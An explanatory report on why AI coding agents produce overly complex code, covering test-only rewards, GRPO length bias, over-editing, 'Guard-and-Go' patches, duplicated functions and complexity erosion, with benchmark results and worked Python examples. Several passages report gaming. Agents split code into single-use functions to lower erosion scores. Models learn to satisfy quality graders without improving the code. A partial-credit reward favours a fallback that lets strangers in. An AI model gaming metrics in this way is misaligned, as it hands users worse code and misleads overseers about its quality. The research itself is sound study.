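Some developers say that tests-only training has this effect. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) describe a model built by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. They write that when tests are the only reward, models "aren't incentivized to write high-quality code" and produce overly verbose code with too many try-catch blocks (error handlers like the one in Fix B).

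The lack of incentive to write simple code follows from how the reward works, but the claim about verbose code is an observation by people who train such models, who published no measurements to support it. Cosine's *Training against slop* makes a similar complaint, that a model can keep passing tests while adding complexity and duplication. Both companies were promoting models they had trained to avoid the problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it.

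### Would extra branches pass more tests?

One possible source of pressure is that extra branches might help code pass tests that the model can't see. Suppose the `can_read` task has a hidden fifth test, in which a visitor who hasn't logged in tries to open a document:

```python
assert not can_read(None, doc)
```

Fix B refuses, because its first line checks for a missing user. Fix A passes `None` to `is_suspended`. We assume this raises an error, so Fix A fails the test. Only Fix B gets a reward, so the mean reward falls to 0.25. Fix B's advantage rises to +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, which means training would reinforce the complicated fix and discourage the simple one.

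When a model is rewarded for passing tests, leaving out a necessary branch can lose it the entire reward, while adding an unnecessary one often makes no difference. A model that can't see the tests may therefore do best by handling cases that nobody mentioned.

Extra code also creates new ways to fail. Suppose the hidden test instead opens the document as a reader, suspends that reader and tries to open it again. Fix A refuses the second attempt, but Fix B uses its cached answer, lets the reader in and fails the test. Whether rewarding passed tests favours simpler or more complex code therefore depends on the tests. Some of the complexity they encourage may also be essential, since a document-sharing service probably should handle visitors who haven't logged in.

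An error handler that guesses an answer might pass a test, whereas a crash would normally fail it. Partial credit could encourage more guessing. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that gives positive feedback for passing any subset of the tests, so that the model can learn from failed attempts.

Suppose the accounts database is unavailable while the original four checks run. Fix A crashes on all four. Fix B grants access to everyone, which is correct for the owner and the listed reader, so it passes two. An all-or-nothing reward gives both fixes zero, while partial credit favours Fix B, which gives strangers access. KAT-Coder's developers also built in rules against writing invalid code, bypassing the intended logic and weakening the tests, which might catch some of this behaviour.

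These examples are inferences from how the rewards work. They fit the complaint about try-catch blocks, but they don't show how often training has this effect.

### Raters that prefer longer answers

Developers also train models on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. If raters or reward models favour long answers, the trained model may learn to write more than it needs to.

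Researchers have measured such a preference in general text. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a study that traced most of the gain in reward during this kind of training to longer responses. Language models used as judges have a similar bias. This could matter for code because some developers use model judges to grade its quality, but a judge that favours long explanations won't necessarily favour long functions.

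GRPO can have a length bias of its own. Its original version divides the adjustment for each response by the response's length, so longer failed responses get a smaller penalty per token. A failed response with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but −0.0001 per token if it is 10,000 tokens long. Kadam cites an analysis which found that dividing by length artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones.

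Among successful responses, the same division favours short ones because it gives each of their tokens a larger boost. Chambon and colleagues avoid both effects by dividing by a fixed 32,768 tokens, whatever the response's length.

Kadam notes that nobody had directly studied how the preference for long answers or GRPO's bias affects code quality. A response includes the model's reasoning as well as its code, and the reasoning can be much longer, so a long response may contain only three lines of code. According to Kadam, researchers have yet to measure directly whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

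### Stopping at the first version that passes

Programmers often get something working and then tidy it up. Under an all-or-nothing reward, tidying code that already passes can't raise the score, but it can lower it. If a clean-up has a 2% chance of making a test fail, the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.98. An agent that reached Fix B first would do best to submit it as it is.

This is also an inference from the reward rule. An agent may tidy its code anyway, because it learned to do so from human examples or because the user asked. It may also keep working because it can't see the tests and so can't confirm that its code will pass. That extra work could remove the cache from Fix B or add another precaution.

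### Costs that favour shorter work

Length also has a price, since every token takes time and money to produce, and some developers include this cost in the reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of Cursor, gives the formula for its length penalty:

penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)].

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent used, while k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, but raising it from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. The same extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on a short job than on a long one. Cursor's developers wanted the model to answer easy requests quickly and work at length on hard ones.

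Fix B takes more tokens to write than Fix A, so a penalty like this gives Fix A a slight advantage. But the penalty covers the whole session, so an agent that writes 20 lines straight away may use fewer tokens than one that reads six files and then writes four lines. The penalty favours the least total work, which is closer to what Hickey called easy than to what he called simple.

The report on Composer 2 also describes how training made code more cluttered. Cursor's developers noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments. They monitor training for such behaviour and sometimes add rewards to deal with it. The comments wouldn't have raised the code's cyclomatic complexity, because comments add no branches.

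Another influence that limits complexity is the models' tendency to write short, standard-looking functions, at least when they work from a brief description. No published measurement combines all these influences, so their net effect is unknown and may well differ from one agent to another.

### What developers reward besides tests

Some current agents are trained on more than tests. Composer 2's training also rewarded coding style. SWE-1.5's training graded its work with ordinary tests, written criteria for code quality, and an agent that tried out the finished product in a web browser. Teo and colleagues did not say how much weight each of the three carried. They described the training as relatively small in scale and expected stronger effects on code quality in later models.

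Developers rarely publish their rewards in full, so outsiders usually can't tell how much an agent's training depends on tests or how it treats complexity. But they can examine the finished code and judge whether passing tests was enough to make it acceptable. Models rewarded for quality can also learn to satisfy the grader without improving the code.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches (sets of changes). The patches came from five models and addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes to real software problems by running tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

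The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To account for this disagreement among maintainers, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average about 24 percentage points below test scores. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

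Complexity was only one possible reason for rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem, and others broke unrelated code. The "code quality" category covered both verbose code and patches that departed from a project's style or standards. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. The study is good evidence that tests miss things maintainers care about, but it doesn't show how many patches were too complicated.

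The test was also harder than ordinary work because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after feedback. METR suggests that better prompts or a chance to revise could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Patches that pass the tests can also do too little. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tested a method in which an agent writes criteria for each task and grades patches against them. Among patches that passed the tests, the method flagged some for unnecessary edits and others for missing edge cases.

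*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cognition benchmark based on the maintainers' standard. More than 20 open-source developers wrote grading criteria for tasks in their own projects. The criteria include tests and can also limit how many lines a patch changes and which files it touches. A language model checks the patch's style and design. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

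One of the tasks shows how working code can fall short. The task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that sends warnings to the standard error stream, the usual channel for error messages. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the stream. The preferred solution produced identical output, so both would pass a test of the program's output.

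But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The model had introduced coupling, because the calling code now depended on where the function sent its output.

Opus 4.8 scored highest when FrontierCode came out in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the hardest third. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores combine correctness, thoroughness and design, so code can score low because it does too little or because it is too complicated.

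## Why agents write new code instead of making small edits or reusing old code

An agent may rewrite lines that were already correct, build around old code it should have deleted, or write a second version of a function the project already has. Researchers have measured all three habits, mostly in 2026, and found that instructions and training can change them considerably.

### Rewriting more than the fix requires

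Over-editing means changing more of the existing code than a correct fix requires. It is hard to measure in ordinary projects because nobody knows the smallest possible fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by introducing the faults themselves. They took correct solutions to 400 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and made one or two tiny changes to each, such as turning `<` into `<=`, so that it failed its tests. The smallest known fix is to undo those changes, which required editing a single token (here, one word or symbol of code) in half the tasks and at most two lines in any task.

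Their main measure is excess edit distance. The distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Then

excess = distance(faulty code, model's fix) − distance(faulty code, smallest fix).

Suppose someone plants a fault in the original `can_read` function by changing `==` to `!=`:

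```python
return user.id != doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers
```

The line has 16 tokens, so the smallest fix has a distance of 1/16, or about 0.06. Now suppose a model repairs the operator but also adds a check for missing inputs:

```python
if user is None or doc is None:
    return False
return user.id == doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers
```

This version has 27 tokens, of which 11 are new and one is a replacement. Its distance is 12/27, or about 0.44, which makes the excess about 0.38. The check also adds 2 to the function's cognitive complexity.

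Zhu, Lim and Kan ran leading models in 50 settings, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The average excess was 0.195 when they asked only for a fix. It fell to 0.131 when they asked the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The added cognitive complexity also fell by 26.6%, and the share of correct fixes rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 settings, and correctness rose in 40.

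The table shows five models without extended reasoning. The first number in each pair is for the plain request, and the second is for the request to preserve code.

| Model | Correct fixes | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% / 93.2% | 0.070 / 0.056 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% / 89.0% | 0.101 / 0.066 | 0.25 / 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% / 88.0% | 0.129 / 0.082 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
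| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% / 83.5% | 0.299 / 0.157 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% / 78.2% | 0.327 / 0.285 | 1.56 / 1.72 |

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction to preserve code. GPT-5.5 with the instruction had more than twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it. The instruction nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess but barely changed the complexity it added, so smaller edits didn't always mean simpler code. The comparison did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

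Agents can add much more code than a fix needs. One fault needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and handling for missing values. The one-line fix passed the same five tests.

An annotator examined 100 correct fixes with a high excess to check whether the large edits were reasonable alternatives to the smallest one. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 of them, valid alternatives in 17 and unclear cases in 4. In a separate comparison, three experienced programmers judged which of two patches was easier to review. The excess measure matched their judgment in 94.8% of the pairs on which they reached a verdict, compared with 72.7% for added cognitive complexity.

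Zhu, Lim and Kan think the models treat a request to repair code as a request to make it robust. The effect of adding a few words to the request supports this. Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably helped. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, for example, the excess rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 with 32 billion.

Asking models for small edits only partly prevents unnecessary changes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76% of unit tests, but that less than 45% of their editing was necessary, even when they were asked for minimal debugging.

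Both benchmarks also use faults planted in otherwise correct code, so preserving the surrounding code is always the right policy in these tests. In a real project, one fault may be a sign that the surrounding code needs rewriting too.

### Rewarding correct fixes can make edits larger

The previous section left open whether rewarding passed tests pushes models towards complicated code or merely fails to discourage it, but there is direct evidence that such rewards push models towards larger edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair functions in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When rewarded only for correctness, the models fixed more faults as training went on, but they also changed more lines.

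The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A "minimal" fix changed no more lines than the reference fix.

| Training reward | Python, correct | Python, correct and minimal | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

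A smaller model had a milder version of the problem in Python. The share of its fixes that were correct rose from 54% to 81%, but the share that were both correct and minimal stayed at about 34%. As a result, the share of its correct fixes that were minimal fell from 63% to 43%.

Ke and colleagues conclude that the models were making large changes until they hit on a correct program, rather than learning to find the fault. If a model can solve a problem from scratch more reliably than it can find someone else's mistake, it gets more reward by rewriting the function, because there is no penalty for replacing more lines.

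Larger edits don't necessarily produce more complex code. In one example, a function that rounds numbers had two operations the wrong way round. The model trained on correctness alone replaced it with a simpler function, about half as long, that no longer handled empty inputs and rounded some negative numbers incorrectly.

Ke and colleagues' alternative is an **edit-aware reward**. A failed fix scores 0, and a correct one scores

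reward = 1 − β × penalty.

The penalty is between 0 and 1 and depends on how many lines the fix changes compared with the other correct fixes in its group. It applies only when a minimum share of the group's fixes are correct. In the best run, that minimum was 80% and β was 0.05.

Suppose a group contains two copies each of Fix A and Fix B for `can_read`, and all four pass. Fix A requires 2 line edits and Fix B requires 19. Their penalties are about 0.27 and 0.73, so their rewards are 0.987 and 0.963. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. If only two of the four fixes passed, the penalty wouldn't apply, and the model would learn only to get the fix right.

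As the table shows, this reward made the larger model's fixes much smaller without making them less correct. The experiments covered only small models repairing single functions, so they don't show how much the same pressure affects leading agents.

### Why reinforcement learning taught small edits better

Zhu, Lim and Kan also tried several ways of teaching a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal fixes. They trained it on one set of fault types, then tested it on those types and 20 new ones.

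| Training method | Correct, familiar faults | Correct, new faults | Excess distance, new faults | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating its own smallest correct fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The first method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce answers. Every answer in training reversed a familiar type of fault, so the model became very good at those reversals but failed on more than half of the new faults. Its low excess is misleading because the measure covers only the fixes that passed.

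In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 fixes for each faulty program. A correct fix scored 0.1 minus its excess distance, and a failed one scored −0.2. The model was learning which of its own fixes to prefer, and that preference can apply to any fault. The method in the middle row of the table supports this explanation. It is also supervised, but it trains on the model's own attempts, and its correctness held up on new faults.

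When the reward depended on correctness alone, the excess on new faults was 0.189 instead of 0.050. Adding a penalty for cognitive complexity backfired, and the trained model added about four times as much complexity as one rewarded only for correctness and edit distance. Zhu, Lim and Kan suspect that the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs.

### Editing another model's code

Agents often work on code that a different model wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes their edits larger. Five models each wrote their own versions of functions from projects in the Rust programming language. Each model then had to make the same changes to its own versions and to the other models' versions.

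The four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 pairings. The differences were as large as 14%, and 7 of them were statistically significant. The likely cause is that each model has its own style preferences. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't follow the pattern. The experiment didn't measure edits to human-written versions or include the largest commercial models, so it provides little evidence about how those models edit human code.

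Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = similarity × execution,

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size ÷ developer's edit size).

The execution score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for still passing the tests it passed before, and up to 0.4 for passing new ones. Training more than halved the model's edits on average, and the share of edits that passed every test rose slightly on code by the other four models. A detailed instruction to change only what was necessary had no consistent effect on this model.

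However, the trained model sometimes did too little. It returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks and sometimes failed to carry out a required rename. The reward formula helps explain this, because leaving the code unchanged can earn about 0.6 if the old code still builds and passes its old tests. A perfect edit the same size as the developer's earns 0.75, but one measured at twice that size earns only 0.6, about the same as changing nothing.

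### Editing code that needs no change

Agents sometimes change code that needs no change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports for bugs that had already been fixed in the code. The agents could add tests or documentation but had no reason to change the program itself. Across five models, they changed it anyway in 35% to 65% of cases.

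Further experiments suggest that the agents often detected that the bug was gone. When the instructions told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug before fixing it, it identified the bug as already fixed in 79.5% of cases but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the instructions added that it could report that the bug was already fixed and make no changes, it identified the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone more often (80.5%).

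Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is responsible because most training tasks require a change. They didn't test this, but if every training task contains a real bug, an agent that submits no changes never earns a reward.

Agents can also fail to make changes that are needed. When the project contained an incorrect or incomplete fix, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of cases, and the instruction that allowed it to make no changes raised this to 81.3%. Agents therefore seem to judge poorly whether code needs a change, as well as tending to make one.

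In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code, using five models in total, to refactor small Java programs ten times in a row, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. Most of the programs were already clean, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Before they first stopped, some had rewritten up to 31 times as much code as the original program contained.

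The first round of refactoring improved the code and sharply reduced its cognitive complexity, which shows that agents can simplify code when that is the task. Later rounds added code and coupling with little further benefit. However, users rarely ask for ten rounds, and an agent that complies is arguably just following instructions.

### Adding instead of removing

People also tend to add when they could remove. In 2021, Adams and colleagues published experiments in which people had to improve things such as a Lego structure, a miniature golf course and a summary of an article. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) recounts that the participants often added something even when removing something would have been simpler.

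Santagata and De Nobili gave language models similar puzzles. In one, the model had to make two Lego towers, one of five bricks and one of four, the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick in 98%. Both solutions are equally good, so the choice reflects a preference rather than a mistake, though the puzzle doesn't involve code.

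*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in software by comparing AI patches for SWE-bench Verified with human developers' patches for the same issues. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, the models removed on average only 65% to 72% of the lines that the developers removed.

The models had usually found the right place. They edited the correct file for more than 92% of the deleted lines, but removed the exact line in only 45% to 52% of cases. (These percentages count every line equally, while the earlier ones average over tasks.)

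In 29% of the patches that passed, the model had kept the code that the developer removed and added a condition or bypass around it, a pattern the researchers call "Guard-and-Go". Suppose the document service abolishes reader lists, so that only owners may open their documents. A developer would delete the second half of the rule:

```python
def can_read(user, doc):
    return user.id == doc.owner
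```

A Guard-and-Go patch might look like this:

```python
def can_read(user, doc):
    if settings.owners_only:
        return user.id == doc.owner
    return user.id == doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers
```

Both versions pass the tests while the setting is on. The second has a cyclomatic complexity of 3, compared with 1 for the first, and it will apply the abolished rule again if anyone turns the setting off.

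Those five models date from 2025, so Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested four newer ones on 34 tasks where deleting code was a large part of the developer's fix. They added a check that fails if a particular piece of old code remains.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also removed the old code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 76.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.8% | 41.2% |
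| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% | 29.4% |

About a third of the passing patches kept code that the developer had removed. Some of these may be valid alternatives, since the check counts only the developer's deletion as correct. The researchers also chose tasks that would expose the problem, so the proportion in ordinary work is probably lower.

One benchmark tests deletion separately from the rest of a repair, with 200 tasks that require only deleting code. Of the twelve models tested, Opus 4.8 did best, with 79%, and the weakest scored 18%. Even when given the exact lines to remove, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 80.5% of cases, and it mostly failed by deleting too much or adding code. A reluctance to delete can't explain those failures, which suggests that models also have trouble controlling where a deletion begins and ends.

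Agents may avoid deleting code partly because their training contains too few examples of deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues added such examples to a small model's training, where they made up 0.7% of the text. The model's rate of deletion avoidance fell by 13.9 percentage points, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.3 points. They tested this at only one scale and call it a proof of concept.

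A similar difference appears in formal mathematics, where people write proofs as code that a computer can check. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reports that humans were 8 to 86 times as likely as agents to remove definitions. However, the researchers prompted the agents to take the next step in a project, which may have encouraged them to add code.

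Agents do sometimes replace old code, and maintainers seem to like it when they do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs run faster, found that accepted fixes had a higher share of deleted lines than rejected ones. The difference held within individual agents and projects, but it doesn't prove that maintainers accepted the fixes because of the deletions.

### Unnecessary checks and fallbacks

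Much of the code that models add is defensive, meaning that it guards against possible failures. It includes input checks, exception handlers that catch almost any error, and fallbacks that supply a substitute when something fails. Zhu, Lim and Kan examined 530 correct fixes with a very high excess edit distance and found that 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks. GPT-5.5 labelled the fixes, many of which it had written itself. Excluding those, the share was 53.0%.

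In one task, the smallest fix was to correct a word count and remove a sorting option that had no effect. GPT-5.5 also added an exception handler and a built-in list of common words as a fallback. Avoiding deletion also often led to fallbacks. In 40.2% of the 550 Guard-and-Go patches that Ebrahimi and colleagues sorted by structure, the old code remained the default for every case except the one in the bug report.

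Ebrahimi and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by GitClear, a company that studies code changes. Across 623 million changes, it found that constructs that hide errors became 47% more common. This trend is consistent with the complaint about AI-written code, but the analysis doesn't directly compare human and AI authors.

Tests often don't run this code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents and found that error handling was the least consistently tested part. Up to 86.0% of it went untested in Java and up to 81.0% in Python. A faulty handler like the one in Fix B can therefore go undetected in a full run of the tests.

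Agents probably add code partly because an extra check can help them pass tests they can't see, as described in the previous section. Another likely cause is that small faults can look like missing safeguards. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that edits were most excessive when they had shifted the boundaries of a list slice (a range of items taken from a list). Models fixed 87.4% of these faults, so difficulty doesn't explain the large edits well. The researchers think this kind of mistake makes the surrounding code look unsafe.

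The models that Improta and colleagues studied, which worked from short descriptions, seem to have written too little defensive code rather than too much. A short description may not give a model enough information about what can go wrong, whereas seeing a fault may lead it to add checks against failures everywhere. Some of the added checks will be useful even if no test requires them.

### Writing functions that already exist

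When a project already has a function that an agent needs, the agent can call it or write a duplicate. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark to measure how often agents write duplicates.

RepoReuse has 75 chains of tasks based on five Python libraries, each with about five turns. In each turn, the agent gets a new requirement and adds code to the project, and that code stays there for later turns. Each turn starts a new session without the earlier conversation, but from the second turn onwards, the request lists and describes the functions the agent wrote earlier and encourages the agent to reuse them. Ma and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 turns.

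A reference solution determines which existing functions are suitable for each turn. The researchers then calculate three measures:

- **Recall** is the share of suitable functions whose source code the agent read during the turn. Reading one line is enough.
- **Reuse rate** is the share of suitable functions that the agent's new code calls.
- **Duplicated chains** are chains in which the agent has reimplemented at least one suitable function. This means that its code doesn't call the function but does call at least 80% of the functions which that function calls. For example, if an existing function calls five others, new code that calls four of those five directly would count.

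| Average across models and harnesses | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the project's original functions | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Reuse of the project's original functions | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Reuse of the agent's own functions | 83.9%* | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

\* Second turn, because the agent has no functions of its own before then.

Missing information probably explains why agents duplicated some of the project's original functions instead of reusing them. An agent can't deliberately reuse a function it doesn't know about, and agents were more likely to reuse these functions if they had read them. But recall of the functions fell by more than half while their reuse fell only slightly. Agents may have learned how to call them from examples in their own earlier code.

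Missing information is a much weaker explanation for why agents do not reuse their own functions. The request listed these functions, and every combination of model and harness read at least 98.9% of the suitable ones, but reuse of them still fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. When agents did not reuse a function, they had still found it and read at least part of it. Ma and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the decision whether to build on existing code, though "decision" here describes only what the agent did and does not imply that it weighed the alternatives.

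One experiment varied the information Qwen3.7-plus was given about its earlier work. With no information, it reused 30.0% of its suitable functions. With the usual list of functions and descriptions, it reused 67.8%. With the complete source code, it reused only 29.2%, and by the fifth turn 94.7% of the chains contained reimplemented code. The source code contained more information than the list, but only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, so the encouragement may have mattered more than the format.

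But with the list, the agent explored less of the project and reused fewer of the original functions (50.5%, compared with 58.9% when it had no information about its earlier work).

The rise in duplicated chains is consistent with agents duplicating code at a steady rate. A chain counts as duplicated permanently after one reimplementation, so the share can only go up. If agents reimplemented something in 13.8% of chains on every turn, independently of earlier turns, about 52% of chains would be affected after five turns (1 − 0.862^5 ≈ 0.52), which is close to the observed 50.8%. Duplicates accumulate, but the rise is not evidence that agents become more likely to create them.

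The fall in reuse of the agents' own functions is better evidence that the habit gets worse, but the growing number of functions to keep track of may partly explain it. Each turn adds three functions, so an agent that completes every turn has three to consider in the second turn and twelve in the fifth. Human programmers might also reuse less as a project grows, but Ma and colleagues didn't test them on the same chains.

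Some models duplicated code much more often than others. In the OpenCode harness, 25.3% of DeepSeek-v4.1-flash's chains contained duplicated code by the fifth turn, compared with 69.3% of Qwen3.7-plus's. DeepSeek's model also passed the most tests, so reusing existing code didn't make its solutions less correct.

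## How complexity builds up when an agent extends its own code

A duplicated function or an unnecessary check stays in the project after the agent's session ends, and the next session builds on it. When agents extend their own programs over several rounds, complexity usually rises and collects in a few large functions. It is less clear whether the added complexity makes the next change harder, because bugs left over from earlier rounds explain much of the trouble agents have.

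### Why one-off benchmarks miss this

In a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, nobody uses an agent's patch again once the tests have run, so a patch that is hard to extend scores the same as one that is easy to extend if both pass. The agent also works within a structure that human developers chose, so it makes few large design decisions.

Orlanski and colleagues built SlopCodeBench to make agents build on their own earlier design decisions. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint the agent writes a program from scratch, and at each later one it extends that program to meet a new specification. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, so the agent chooses its own files, functions and data structures. The agent never sees the tests.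 Each checkpoint starts a fresh session in which only the program's folder is kept, so the agent has to work out its earlier design from the code.

### A search tool in five checkpoints

One of the problems asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. The requirements arrive in this order:

1. Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a pattern of characters), and print the location of each match.
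2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match the structure of code as well as its text. Patterns can contain placeholders, and a repeated placeholder has to match the same text each time. For example, `$X == $X` would find places where a program compares something with itself.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code's syntax tree, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

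A short loop that reads each Python file and searches it as text is enough for the first checkpoint. It is no longer enough at the third, where the tool needs a parser for each language. An agent could separate the parsing from the matching, so that the fifth checkpoint needs little more than three new parsers. It could instead add another branch to the loop. In one agent's solution, a function called `find_matches_in_file()` had reached 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop.

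Orlanski and colleagues point out that an agent that hard-codes Python at the start faces rewrites later. But the first specification mentions only Python, and preparing for six languages would add complexity nobody had asked for. A good programmer might also write the simple loop first and reorganise it at the third checkpoint. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents reorganise code at least as much as it tests whether they plan ahead.

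### How erosion and verbosity work

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Each function first gets a complexity mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(source lines).

The square root limits the influence of length, so a function with four times as many lines has only twice the mass. Then

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions.

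Suppose a program has a 100-line function with a complexity of 24, a 25-line function with a complexity of 5 and a 16-line function with a complexity of 3. An agent can add a new feature to the largest function, which increases its length to 121 lines and its complexity to 30, or write a separate 25-line function with a complexity of 6.

| Version | Masses | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 240, 25, 12 | 240 ÷ 277 = 0.87 |
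| Feature inside the largest function | 330, 25, 12 | 330 ÷ 367 = 0.90 |
| Feature in its own function | 240, 25, 12, 30 | 240 ÷ 307 = 0.78 |

The cyclomatic complexities add up to 38 in both of the extended versions. Erosion differs because it depends on where the complexity is.

This makes the score easy to lower. Cutting the largest function into three pieces with complexities of 9, 9 and 8 would reduce erosion from 0.87 to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions. Such a split helps readers if each piece makes sense on its own, but the score doesn't measure that.

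There is evidence that agents lower their erosion scores by splitting code into functions that are called only once. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, sharply reduced erosion on SlopCodeBench by showing agents complexity scores as they worked. When the researchers folded single-use functions back into their callers, only 8% to 18% of the reduction remained for three of the four models. Total branching still fell by 14% to 21% for those models, so the programs did get somewhat simpler.

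The second measure is

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or flagged as wasteful ÷ all lines.

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are flagged as wasteful or duplicated, with lines that are both counted once. If a 200-line program has 60 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 of these are both, its verbosity is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40. A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a loop that copies a list item by item for no reason. Orlanski and colleagues based the patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen and on complaints from social media. They aimed the patterns at agents' habits, so the patterns may miss the ways human programmers waste lines.

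### What happened to the programs

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, telling them only to solve the specification and keep track of dependencies. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. From the first checkpoint to the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Programs with more features naturally have more complex functions, but erosion is a share, so it stays level if new code is distributed the same way as the old.

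The rise in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns barely changed. Ma and colleagues similarly found that duplicated functions accumulated over successive tasks on RepoReuse.

In the clearest example, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool called forge over eight checkpoints. Its `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its cyclomatic complexity from 13 to 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used Python's standard library to read the options that users type. The last version read them by hand, with code like this for each of seven options:

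```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word.split("=", 1)[1]
    i += 1
```

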